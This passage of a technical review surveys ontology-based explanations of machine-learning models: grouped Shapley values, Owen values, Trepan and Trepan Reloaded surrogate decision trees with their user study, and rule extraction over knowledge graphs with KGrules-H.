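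The same reasoning works for any such effect. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that a Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its features. Suppose an effect requires t features from g concepts, and k of those features belong to heart disease. Adding up the features' Shapley values gives heart disease k/t of the effect, while treating each concept as one player gives it 1/g. In the example, these fractions are 2/3 and 1/2. If only two features interact, the fractions are equal. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) finds the same pattern for importance over a whole dataset, where the difference between the two methods contains only higher-order interactions between groups because the two-way ones cancel out.

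Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two methods agree if the model adds up separate effects for each group and the groups are statistically independent. They violated these conditions in simulations with ten features in three or five groups. In linear models, stronger correlation between the features widened the gap between the methods, while adding products of features from different groups did not. A model with non-linear pairwise effects showed a large gap even when all the features were independent. Exact values would agree in that case, so the gap most likely comes from error in the estimates, which used 1,000 random samples.

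### Which number to show

The sum measures the total credit given to the heart-disease columns when every column counts as a separate contributor. The one-player value measures how much heart disease as a whole contributes alongside the other concepts, which is usually closer to what a doctor is asking.

The sum also depends on how the hospital stores its data. Heart failure might take up two columns, and the model might add the 12 hours only when both were filled in along with the other two conditions. Each of the four features would then get 3 hours, and heart disease's share would rise from 8 hours to 9, although the patient and the prediction had not changed. If heart disease were treated as one player, it would still get 6 hours.

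One-player values have a different weakness. They depend on how the developer groups the other features. Suppose the 12 hours also required kidney disease. If pneumonia and kidney disease were separate concepts, heart disease would get a third of the 12 hours, or 4. If the developer combined them as "other illnesses", heart disease would get 6. The sum would be 6 either way, because it uses values calculated before the developer grouped the features.

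The literature is divided on whether to sum the Shapley values of a group's features or treat the group as one player. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it is not in general a proper Shapley value for the group and takes longer to compute. With 50 features in 5 groups, treating each group as one player reduces the number of terms by a factor of more than 10 trillion. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), which values groups of training data, proves that the sum is the only method that satisfies its axioms. Both positions are mathematically sound because they start from different requirements. For a doctor, the one-player value seems the better default, provided the developer follows Mei and Lin's advice to fix the groups before looking at the results.

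A single value for a concept does not show which of the features grouped under it affected the prediction. In a car-insurance example, Jullum and colleagues found that "personal information" did most to raise one woman's predicted chance of making a claim. They called this unsurprising, given her 27-mile drive to work and two children who drive. That explanation may well be right, but the group had 13 features, including income and education, and its one value cannot separate their effects.

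Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divide a concept's value among its members. They average only over orders that keep the members of a concept together. In the hospital example, this rules out the two orders in which pneumonia comes between the heart conditions. The remaining four give 23 hours for heart failure, 7 for atrial fibrillation and 16 for pneumonia. The heart conditions add up to 30, the same as the one-player value. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows that this holds in general, and Mei and Lin extend the method to hierarchies with more levels. A doctor could therefore open "heart disease" on a screen and see parts that add up to its total.

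The drawback is that the hierarchy now affects the values of single features. All three conditions are equally necessary for the 12 extra hours, but the Owen method gives pneumonia 6 of them and each heart condition 3, only because the ontology groups the heart conditions together. Owen values therefore violate the symmetry principle, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) states as a theorem. For the same reason, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, warn that the method's usefulness depends critically on how people define the groups.

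### When the ontology's hierarchy does not fit the arithmetic

In a medical ontology, a disease often has several parents. Pneumonia is both a lung disease and an infection, so a program that adds its 14 hours to both concepts, along with 32 hours for heart disease, would report 32 + 14 + 14 = 60 hours instead of 46. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that sums over groups match the total only if the groups cover every feature and do not overlap. It suggests putting any leftover features in a residual group and rescaling the results. Here, rescaling would cut heart disease from 32 hours to 24.5 only because the program counted pneumonia twice. Counting each feature under one concept and mentioning the other parent in words would be clearer.

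*Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI as Complementary Resources for Urban Mining* (Gronewald, Emrich and Mehdiyev, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for audits of buildings before demolition, in which a model identifies reusable parts. The rule would add up contributions along part-whole links, for instance from a door's seal and leaf to the door, but never along "is a kind of" links. This is sensible when both labels describe the same object. A fire door is a door, so adding the contributions of both labels would count the same object twice. Heart failure and atrial fibrillation, however, are separate columns that can each change the prediction, so it is legitimate to add their contributions. The label should attribute the 32 hours to the heart-disease features in the record.

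Some features may also have no matching concept. Gronewald and colleagues note that their method leaves a contribution ungrounded if the knowledge graph has nothing to attach it to. A display should show the hours from these features as "other features" so that the total still adds up.

### The comparison patient

All the hours so far are relative to a reference patient with none of the three conditions. If the reference patient already had pneumonia, the model would predict 106 hours for that patient, leaving 36 hours to explain. Of these, 26 would be attributed to heart failure, 10 to atrial fibrillation and none to pneumonia, even though the model and the patient being explained are the same as before.

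*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, which equals 1 when both inputs are 1. Compared with (0, 0), each input gets 1/2 of the credit, since neither has any effect alone. Compared with (0, 1), the first input gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the output relative to different baselines.

SHAP usually compares the prediction for a case with the average prediction over a set of background cases that mixes many kinds of patient. An ontology can help define a more meaningful comparison group, such as "patients admitted with a lung infection". A doctor on a respiratory ward would probably find "36 hours longer than for a patient with only pneumonia" more useful than a comparison with the whole hospital. The display needs to name the comparison group, because "pneumonia: 0 hours" would otherwise look like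 a mistake.

### Correlated features

Suppose another model adds 20 hours for heart failure and ignores a column for diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Half of the patients in the data have both the diagnosis and the drug, and the other half have neither. The model adds 10 hours on average, so the explanation for a patient with both must account for the 10 hours above that average.

| How the method fills in an unknown feature | Heart failure | Diuretics |
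|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the other columns | 10 | 0 |
| Using what the known columns imply | 5 | 5 |

The random version reflects what the model uses, but it requires running the model on invented patients who have the diagnosis without the drug, or the drug without the diagnosis, and no patient in the data is like that. The version that preserves correlations avoids such patients, but it splits the hours between the drug and the diagnosis because the diagnosis can be inferred from the drug.

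If the ontology puts both columns under "heart failure and its treatment", the concept gets 10 hours either way. If it puts diuretics under "medication", the correlation-aware version gives medication 5 hours for a column the model doesn't use. A doctor might conclude that the model uses the prescription to predict a longer stay.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. The second approach combines contributions that correlation has spread across many features. An ontology groups only by meaning, so a developer should check for strong correlations between concepts before showing a doctor the results. If two concepts are strongly correlated, it may be better to merge them or to show both versions of the attribution.

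### Positive and negative effects

The contributions of features within a concept can cancel out. If an emergency operation adds 30 hours to a prediction and keyhole surgery subtracts 28, the total for "surgery" is 2 hours. Surgery would then appear near the bottom of a ranked list, even though both features had large effects on the prediction. Printing +30 and −28 beside the total fixes this.

*HallmarkGraph*, a classifier of tumour subtypes, avoids cancellation in a different way. Its developers rank the "hallmarks" of cancer by averaging the absolute SHAP values of each hallmark's genes. In the surgical example, this gives (30 + 28) / 2 = 29 hours, so surgery no longer looks unimportant, but the doctor cannot tell whether it lengthened or shortened the predicted stay. Averaging also means that adding ten irrelevant columns to the concept would reduce its score to 58 / 12, or about 5 hours.

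Averaging over patients can also hide effects. In *SurgeryLSTM*, lumbar decompression increased the predicted stay for some patients and decreased it for others, so its average contribution would understate how much it affected individual predictions.

### What attribution and ontologies each contribute

Attribution provides a quantity calculated from the model. No medical ontology could imply that heart disease added 30 hours to this prediction.

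But the 30 hours describe one model and are weak evidence about heart disease itself. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that a linear model and a tree-based model can make identical predictions on held-out data and still have different attributions. The tree-based model can learn an interaction between two features, while the linear one spreads the effect over each of them and any correlated columns. Grouping both models' attributions under the same domain concept would not remove this difference.

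An ontology supplies the meaning of a column, a choice of level of detail, and relations between things. The relations matter most when an expert wants to act on a prediction. In Gronewald and colleagues' example, an auditor asks why a door has a low predicted reuse value. A search for changes that would raise the prediction finds two options, a different core material or bolts in place of glue. The knowledge graph records that the door is in a fire-compartment wall, which rules out a core that is not fire-rated, so the auditor is left with the bolts. The auditor needs the graph for that rule and attribution to see what the model's prediction depends on. The example is invented, and the paper reports no data from real audits.

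There is some evidence for combining ontologies with SHAP-style explanations in classification. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj, 2021) used an ontology to generalise such explanations on nine biological datasets. It reports that the results were compact, and more informative than linking ontology terms directly to feature names. In finance, *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) found that Shapley values for single features can contradict domain knowledge where values for groups agree with it. This agreement is welcome if the model is sound, but if the model has learned something wrong, experts need an explanation that shows the conflict with domain knowledge.

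### Regression systems that use an ontology

An ontology can describe a regression system in detail without explaining its predictions. In *FIDES*, Esnaola-Gonzalez and Bermúdez recorded the models that forecast hourly electricity demand for 122 buildings in Lanzarote, along with 181,536 forecasts made over 62 days. For one building, the forecast for 11:00 was 1,113 watt-hours. A manager can look up the algorithm, its settings and its typical error of 242 watt-hours, but cannot find out whether the hour or the day of the week raised the forecast, because none of the system's four functions provides feature attributions. Three people gave the system an average usability score of 80.8 out of 100, which applies to its record-keeping.

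Rožanec and Mladenić (2021), in *Semantic XAI for contextualized demand forecasting explanations*, linked feature attributions to an ontology. They used three years of data from the car industry to forecast demand for 56 materials with support vector regression. For each forecast, the attribution method LIME varied the inputs slightly, fitted a simple model to the resulting predictions, and used that model to rank the features. A knowledge graph then replaced the top features with broader concepts. For instance, GDP and the unemployment rate became "economic context", and averages of earlier orders became "past demand". Using broader concepts also kept details of the company's model confidential.

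The system added news stories and suggested datasets that might improve the model. Rožanec and Mladenić checked all 168 explanations from the last three months of data by hand:

| Item shown to the planner | Share judged relevant | Share of listings that were distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Three news stories per forecast | 97% | 11% |
| Three keywords from the news per forecast | 78% | 9% |
| One suggested dataset per forecast | 56% | 41% |

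Most of the stories were relevant, but the same few kept coming up. One suggested dataset covered ozone pollution, which the team traced to car exhaust. These scores measure the added context, which may have had no influence on the forecast. The evaluation did not test whether "economic context" accurately summarized what the model used, or whether planners made better decisions. Because the system passes on a ranking, a planner learns that past demand mattered but not how many units it added.

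In *Biologically informed deep learning for explainable epigenetic clocks*, Prosz, Pipek and colleagues (2024) built the hierarchy into the regression model itself. Their neural network, XAI-AGE, predicts people's ages from chemical marks on their DNA. It connects these marks to genes and the genes to 3,007 biological pathways from the Reactome database, following the database's hierarchy. Each pathway has its own node, so the attribution method DeepLIFT can score it directly, without adding up feature scores afterwards.

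The team used 6,547 samples and kept a quarter for testing. XAI-AGE had a median error of 2.83 years, against 3 years for a standard linear method. A network with no biological structure was more accurate than either, but had over 200 times as many parameters. The pathway scores changed with age: the importance of DNA repair declined, while that of a broad category called "disease" stayed flat until about 70 and then rose quickly.

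Prosz and colleagues say that the meaning of a positive or negative score is "still not well understood". A biologist therefore cannot conclude that DNA repair lowered a person's predicted age by two years, whereas a doctor can read +30 hours as the amount heart disease added to a prediction. Concepts overlap here too. The HIV pathway shares important ageing genes with other pathways, so it came out as more important than it probably is.

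Gaps in the hierarchy can reduce accuracy. *Using buccal methylomic data to create explainable aging clocks* applied a similar design to cheek-swab samples. Of 10,000 DNA sites whose marks correlated with age, only 2,421 had a link to a gene, so the pathway model could not use the rest. Its mean error was 3.4 years, modestly worse than that of a network of the same size without the biological structure.

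*Precious1GPT* leaves the model unrestricted and uses Reactome only afterwards. Its developers took the 100 genes with the highest SHAP values in an age-prediction model, then tested which pathways contained more of them than expected by chance. Amino acid transport across the cell membrane was one such pathway. This gives biologists familiar pathways to investigate, but it weights all 100 genes equally and ignores whether each raised or lowered the predicted age. Adding up the contributions by pathway would have kept both size and direction, but would have required deciding where to count genes that belong to several pathways.

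## Summarising a classifier with an ontology-guided decision tree

Attribution explains one prediction at a time. A bank manager responsible for a neural network that approves and refuses loans also needs to know how it treats applicants in general, which is hard to learn from reading thousands of attributions. A decision tree can summarise the network's behaviour. It starts with a question such as "Is the applicant married?", and each answer leads to another question or to a decision, so a person can follow it by hand. The trees described here are surrogates for a whole classifier, although some other methods fit a small tree around a single case, such as one patient.

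### How Trepan grows a tree

In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an algorithm called Trepan. It needs no access to the inside of the network, only the ability to submit cases and read the answers, so it also works with other kinds of classifier. For a loan network, it works like this:

1. The network labels every application in the training data, and its decisions replace the true labels.
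2. Trepan makes up more applications. It picks each value at random, according to how common that value is in the training data, and the network labels these applications too.
3. Trepan chooses the question that best separates the network's approvals from its refusals.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 in each branch, making up only applications that fit the answers so far.
5. A branch ends in a decision once nearly all its cases have the same label. The whole tree stops growing when it reaches a size limit.

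The made-up applications keep Trepan from running short of data as the tree grows. If only 12 real applicants are self-employed, unmarried and on a low income, an ordinary tree-growing algorithm has to choose the next question based on those 12 alone. Trepan can submit as many made-up applicants with the same characteristics to the network as necessary, and Craven and Shavlik set it to consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

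Trepan first expands the branch with the most room for improvement. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 10% of the applicants and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it before a branch with 40% of the applicants and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.

On four datasets, the predictions of Trepan's trees matched those of their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. The trees were also small. In a task to find the parts of DNA that code for proteins, a tree trained directly on the data had 155 questions. Trepan's tree had 10, though some combined several conditions, and it was slightly more accurate.

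Like some versions of SHAP, Trepan picks the values of different features independently, so unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with a retirement income, can influence the tree. However, Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real cases, so their figures do show how well the trees copy the networks on realistic data.

Researchers still grow trees on a model's outputs in this way. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does so for a classifier that labels the nodes of a graph, then turns the tree into one rule per class. It attributes any disagreement between the rules and the classifier to the limit on the tree's size and the set of conditions the tree is allowed to use. An ontology affects that set of conditions.

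### Giving general concepts an advantage

*TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019) changed how the TREPAN algorithm chooses a tree's questions. The researchers expected people to find a tree easier to understand if its questions were about general concepts. The new version chooses from the same features as before but ranks them differently. It does not merge features or replace them with broader ones.

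The ranking starts from information gain, which measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the network's decision:

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σⱼ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) × H(Sⱼ), where H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p

S is the set of cases in a branch, and Sⱼ is the subset with the jth answer to a question about feature X. H is the entropy of a set, and p is the share of its cases in each class. Entropy is 1 if the cases are half approvals and half refusals, and 0 if they are all one or the other.

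Trepan Reloaded then calculates how specific a feature's concept is, which it calls the information content:

IC(X) = 1 − log(subconcepts of X) / log(subconcepts in the whole ontology)

The subconcepts of X are X itself, everything below it in the hierarchy, and the empty concept, which logicians place at the bottom of every hierarchy. In a small loan ontology, the paper counts 13 subconcepts in total, 12 of them under Entity and 2 under LoanApplicant:

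- IC(Entity) = 1 − log 12 / log 13 ≈ 0.03 (the paper prints 0.04)
- IC(LoanApplicant) = 1 − log 2 / log 13 ≈ 0.73

The last step reduces the information gain of specific features:

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X, S)

A feature linked to Entity would keep 97% of its information gain, and one linked to LoanApplicant only 27%.

This can change which question comes first. The made-up example below adds marital status, with nothing under it, to the loan ontology, which brings the total to 14 subconcepts. Gender has four: itself, Male, Female and the empty concept. The network has approved 50 of 100 applicants.

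| | Marital status | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in each group | 40 of 50 married, 10 of 50 unmarried | 37 of 50 men, 13 of 50 women |
| Information gain | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| Subconcepts | 2 | 4 |
| 1 − IC | 0.263 | 0.525 |
| Adjusted gain | 0.073 | **0.091** |

The tree splits on gender, even though marital status separates the approvals from the refusals better. Since log 4 is twice log 2, the tree splits on gender whenever gender's information gain is more than half that of marital status.

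The result depends on how much detail the ontology's developer includes. If the developer lists single, married, divorced and widowed under marital status, that concept has six subconcepts and scores higher, 0.172 to 0.083, even though the applicants and the network haven't changed. A concept can therefore count as "general" just because the developer described it in more detail.

Features missing from the ontology get an adjusted gain of zero, however informative they are. This rule doesn't follow from the preference for general concepts. The formula for information content gives missing features a value of 0, which would let them keep their full gain, but the definition of IG′ makes an exception for them. A less strict rule would treat a missing feature like a concept with nothing below it, so that it could still be chosen for a split if its information gain were large enough.

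### The user study

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested whether people understood the new trees better. They used a dataset of loan applications and one of heart-disease patients, and wrote an ontology of just under 30 classes for each. They trained a neural network on each dataset, then used each algorithm to extract a small, a medium and a large tree from each network, making twelve trees. The largest had up to 30 questions.

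The 63 participants watched a short video about decision trees and then answered questions online, 34 of them about loans and 29 about heart disease. They did not know which trees came from an ontology. There were four tasks:

- **Classification:** use the tree to decide a case, such as a man with two children and an income above €50,000.
- **Inspection:** judge whether a statement about the tree is true, such as "your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan", for a male applicant.
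- **Comparison:** look at two trees of the same size and rate which is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** say what a refused applicant could do to get a different decision.

Participants rated their confidence and the tree's understandability from 1 to 5.

| Task and measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| Classification: time | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
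| Classification: confidence | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| Classification: understandability | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection: correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection: time | 28 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Inspection: confidence | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| Inspection: understandability | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment: correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| Empowerment: time | 117 seconds | 58 seconds |

The ontology trees did better on every measure. Participants also preferred them in the comparison task, most clearly when the trees were small or medium-sized. The improvement in correct answers on the empowerment task was clear only for loans.

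The ontology-guided trees were almost as faithful to the networks as ordinary trees. Average fidelity fell from 92.73% to 92.63% for loans and from 89.23% to 88.17% for heart disease. The heart dataset has only 303 patients, so in a test set of about a hundred, the drop for heart disease amounts to one patient. Confalonieri and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because perfect fidelity would mean keeping the network itself and having no explanation.

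The ontology tree for loans copies the network less faithfully than the ordinary tree does, but it is easier to read, and a rough calculation suggests that people would predict the network's decisions more accurately with it. If people's mistakes in reading a tree are unrelated to the tree's mistakes in copying the network, a reader using the ontology tree would predict the network's decision correctly in 0.94 × 0.9263 + 0.06 × 0.0737 ≈ 88% of cases, where the second term covers pairs of mistakes that cancel out. With the ordinary tree, the figure is 82%.

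However, neither tree is a good replacement for the network. On the heart data, the network diagnosed 94.65% of test patients correctly, compared with 82.80% for the ontology trees. Trees trained directly on the patients' true diagnoses reached 81.97%, but were considerably more complex.

### Different accounts of the same network

Fidelity does not measure what a reader would conclude about the network from a tree, as the small loan trees show. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use either feature. The ontology treated gender as more general than being married or self-employed, and gender became the first question in the tree. A manager who read this tree would conclude that the network looks at gender first and ignores credit history. The ordinary tree, extracted from the same network, gives a different impression, although the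 two algorithms' average fidelity on the loan data differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

This affects how to read the study's results, because Confalonieri and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it agreed with the tree. Someone using the ontology tree who said that education does not affect the decision would be marked correct, even if education strongly affects the network. The question would also be easy, since the reader only has to notice that the tree never mentions education. In the empowerment task, a refused applicant could give a "correct" answer without learning that a better credit record might help. The ontology trees also made people more confident, which is a drawback if the tree is wrong about the network.

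Two trees can agree with a network equally well and still differ greatly, usually because features carry overlapping information. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can omit the feature the model uses. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value. If the model checks whether the second feature is at least zero, an explanation that checks the first instead will always agree with it.

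They also tested how this affects people's trust. They built a model that predicted which defendants were too risky to release on bail, using race and gender but not earlier time in jail or earlier failures to appear in court, which law students considered relevant. Then they showed 41 law students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

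| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences between groups are very large. The researchers had also warned participants that the explanations showed only correlations. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately left out race and gender, but an ontology with no concept for race would have the same effect even if nobody intended it.

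In the loan example, the tree could instead exaggerate the role of gender. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that their trees could help to identify bias, and mention the gender question as a possible case. But the tree-building algorithm favoured gender, so its position at the top of the tree is weak evidence that the network discriminates. A more informative test would be to switch the gender on real applications, run the network again and count how many decisions change.

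*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds nearly all the small decision trees in a "Rashomon set", the set of all models of a given kind that perform almost equally well on a dataset. To see how much choice there is between trees, a developer could run the software with the network's decisions as the labels and look for features that appear in every near-optimal tree. If credit history were in all of them, a tree without it would be hard to defend. If it were in only half, an expert could reasonably choose from whichever half was easier to read, as long as nobody presented the choice as a discovery about the network.

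### Whether general concepts caused the improvement

The study compared trees that differed in several ways. Trepan Reloaded favours general concepts, but it also removes features that are missing from the ontology, and either change could make a tree easier to read. Its trees were also slightly simpler, although the ontology still had a clear effect after the researchers adjusted for complexity. Testing an ordinary Trepan tree restricted to the features in the ontology would help separate the two changes. If people understood it as well as the Trepan Reloaded trees, the preference for general concepts would not have helped.

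The study also used only six trees of each kind. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between individual trees, so it shows only that people understood these particular ontology trees better. Another dataset or ontology might give a different result.

The psychological evidence supports general concepts less well than Confalonieri and colleagues suggest. They cite *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) to support the claim that people find general concepts easier to understand and learn, but Rosch and colleagues found an advantage for a middle level, which they called the basic level. People can list many features that chairs share but few that all furniture shares, and they can add only a few more for kitchen chairs. Children also learn words like "chair" first. Trepan Reloaded's formula, however, would give "furniture"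 more weight than "chair", and "physical object" more than either.

For experts, the best level may be even more specific. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) studied 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, most with more than 20 years of experience. In their own field, the experts knew roughly as many distinguishing features of specific kinds, such as robins, as of birds in general. They were as likely to name a picture "robin" as "bird", and recognised it equally quickly as either. Outside their field, they preferred the basic level, as people usually do.

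A cardiologist might therefore prefer a question about atrial fibrillation to one about heart disease. This is not certain, because diagnoses are more abstract than birds, and Tanaka and Taylor mention an earlier study in which expert clinical psychologists' categories were less distinct than those of novices. But Confalonieri and Guizzardi also expect doctors to want more detail than lay readers about the attributes behind a diagnosis. Weakening or even reversing the preference for general concepts might make sense for a medical audience.

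The study can't settle how domain experts would respond to the trees, because its participants weren't chosen for their knowledge of lending or cardiology. Confalonieri and colleagues recruited them from among students, friends and acquaintances. Of the 63 participants, 28 had a PhD and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. A loan officer would probably know that credit history matters and might find a tree that left it out harder to believe, even if it was easy to follow.

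### Practical limits

Trepan Reloaded needs an ontology that already covers the model's features, which Confalonieri and colleagues present as its main limitation. They say that where features have no defined meaning, such as the pixels of an image, someone must first build a layer that defines it. According to Confalonieri and Guizzardi, even matching the features to an existing ontology requires human supervision and manual corrections.

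Models with many features are also difficult to summarise, because a small tree can use only a few of those features. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest using the ontology to group features into broader concepts, so that one question could cover several features. They point to ConceptTree, an earlier variant of Trepan that groups economic indicators in this way. It preserved accuracy and fidelity, but its developers did not test it with users.

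Letting the tree grow solves only part of the problem. In *Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models*, Confalonieri, Galliani and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that people struggle to follow the overall structure of very large trees, or to work out whether a different value for one feature would have changed the decision. They propose comparing trees with weighted checklists, which assign points to each condition and set a threshold for the total. Their example is Florida's score sheet for felonies, where possession of cocaine as the main offence scores 16 points, a moderate injury to a victim scores 18, and a total above 44 makes prison compulsory. A checklist makes it easier to see how much each condition counts, but takes more effort to interpret at first.

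Before growing the tree, a developer can prevent the worst omissions by listing every feature that has no concept in the ontology and measuring how much the network's decisions change when those features change. In the loan example, this would show whether credit history needs a concept. If there is no time to add one, the developer should at least tell the manager, in a note beside the tree, that the algorithm could not use credit history or education.

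## Finding rules that describe which cases a classifier selects

A decision tree is readable only if its features mean something to the reader. When a classifier's input is a recording of a cough, the features are thousands of sound measurements, and a tree or attribution built on them would not help a doctor. One alternative is to describe the cases instead of the inputs. A doctor notes findings such as a dry cough or a sore throat, and software looks for a combination of findings that matches the patients the classifier selected.

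Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues (2024) develop this method in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*. It follows the three steps of an earlier paper, *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (2022):

1. Build an explanation dataset, a set of cases that the classifier can process and that also have a description in an ontology's concepts.
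2. Run the classifier on every case and note which ones it puts in the class of interest.
3. Search for a query over the descriptions that returns those cases and as few others as possible.

The search for rules uses the descriptions, which the classifier never receives, and does not use the sound. The concepts come from people or from separate software, whereas Papi's mappings calculate them from the features. The method therefore works with any classifier, whatever its input.

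### Five patients with coughs

Liartis and colleagues explain the method with an invented classifier that predicts from a cough recording whether the patient should seek medical advice.

| Patient | Recorded findings | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sore throat | No advice needed |
| 2 | Dyspnoea (shortness of breath) | No advice needed |
| 3 | Sore throat, dyspnoea | Seek advice |
| 4 | Sore throat, dry cough | Seek advice |
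| 5 | Sore throat, loose cough | Seek advice |

The ontology is a small hierarchy based on SNOMED CT, a large collection of clinical terms:

- DryCough ⊑ Cough and LooseCough ⊑ Cough
- Cough ⊑ LungFinding and Dyspnoea ⊑ LungFinding
- LungFinding ⊑ Finding and SoreThroat ⊑ Finding

Patients 3, 4 and 5 share only one recorded term, "sore throat", and patient 1 has it too. Without the hierarchy, no single combination of findings picks out exactly these three patients. Each would need a separate rule, which would be little more informative than listing the patients by name.

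The hierarchy shows that patients 3, 4 and 5 also share a lung finding. A dry cough is a cough and a cough is a lung finding, so patient 4 has a lung finding even though nobody recorded it in those words. Patient 5 has one for the same reason, and patient 3's dyspnoea is also a lung finding. The rule "a sore throat and a lung finding" therefore fits all three. It leaves out patient 1, who has no recorded lung finding, and patient 2, who has no recorded sore throat. If the ontology's developer had forgotten to place dry cough under cough, the rule would miss patient 4.

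As in Papi and colleagues' method, a query returns only its certain answers, the cases that must satisfy it. Patient 4 is a certain answer to "has a lung finding" because anyone with a dry cough must have a lung finding. The query doesn't return Patient 1, because the record doesn't show whether this patient also has a lung finding.

Liartis and colleagues call a rule correct if the classifier puts all of its certain answers in the class. Any certain answers outside the class are exceptions, and the rule would become correct if the developer removed them from the explanation dataset. Three measures compare the certain answers, A, with the set of cases the classifier selected, P:

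- Recall = |A ∩ P| / |P|, the share of selected cases that the rule covers
- Precision = |A ∩ P| / |A|, the share of covered cases that the classifier selected
- Overlap = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|, which is 1 only if the two sets are identical (the paper calls it "degree")

| Rule for "seek advice" | Patients covered | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and a lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
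| Cough | 4, 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | None |
| Sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Patient 1 |
| Dyspnoea | 2, 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Patient 2 |

The dyspnoea rule covers two patients, one of whom is among the three selected patients. Together, the two sets contain four patients and share one, so the overlap is 1/4.

"Cough" and "sore throat" each match the classifier on four of the five patients, a fidelity of 80%. "Cough" misses patient 3, while "sore throat" wrongly includes patient 1. A rule can also be correct but nearly useless, like "loose cough", which covers only patient 5.

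### How the search works

The number of possible queries can be infinite, so software can't try them all. The team's main algorithm, KGrules-H, starts from single cases and generalises:

1. Add every fact that the ontology implies, such as patient 4's lung finding.
2. For each selected case, write the most specific query, which contains everything known about that case.
3. Merge the two most similar queries into a more general one that covers the cases of both.
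4. Repeat until only one query is left, and keep every merged query as a candidate rule.

The algorithm measures how different two queries are by counting the concepts and links in each that have no counterpart in the other. Patients 4 and 5 differ by two concepts, dry cough and loose cough. Patients 3 and 4 differ by three, because patient 3 has dyspnoea and patient 4 has both dry cough and cough. The algorithm therefore merges patients 4 and 5 first, which gives "a sore throat and a cough". Merging that with patient 3 gives "a sore throat and a lung finding", which is the exact rule.

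The early merges tend to produce precise rules that cover few cases, and the later ones produce general rules with exceptions. The team scores all the candidate rules and shows users the best one on each measure.

The most thorough way to merge two queries keeps everything they have in common. If any query returns exactly the selected cases, this method always finds one. If none does, its last query returns all the selected cases and as few others as possible. But the merged queries can become enormous, because the method pairs every finding in one description with every finding in the other. Merging the descriptions of 20 patients with two findings each could produce a query with over a million findings, nearly all of them redundant. The software deletes redundant findings after each merge, but may miss some.

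Two shortcuts avoid this growth but lose the guarantee. KGrules-HT discards any merged query above a size limit. Greedy matching pairs each finding with at most one counterpart and keeps only what the pairs share. ails-lab's *KGRules-H* provides public Python code for the algorithms.

Step 1 also limits which ontologies can be used, because some imply infinitely many facts. This can happen even in DL-Lite, the simple family of logics that Papi and colleagues use for their explanations.

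### Comparison with other rule methods

Liartis and colleagues first tested KGrules-H on a table with readable features, to compare it with methods that build rules directly from features. The Mushroom dataset describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 properties, such as cap shape and habitat. A small neural network classified them without error. The researchers then used each method to look for rules that reproduced the network's output on mushrooms held back for testing.

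| Method | Fidelity with 100 cases | Fidelity with 4,000 cases | Rules (4,000 cases) | Average conditions per rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGrules-H | 92.70% | 100% | 10 | 14.2 | 34 seconds |
| RuleMatrix | 94.53% | 100% | 7 | 1.43 | 43 seconds |
| Skope-rules | 97.01% | 96.85% | 2 | 2 | 3 seconds |

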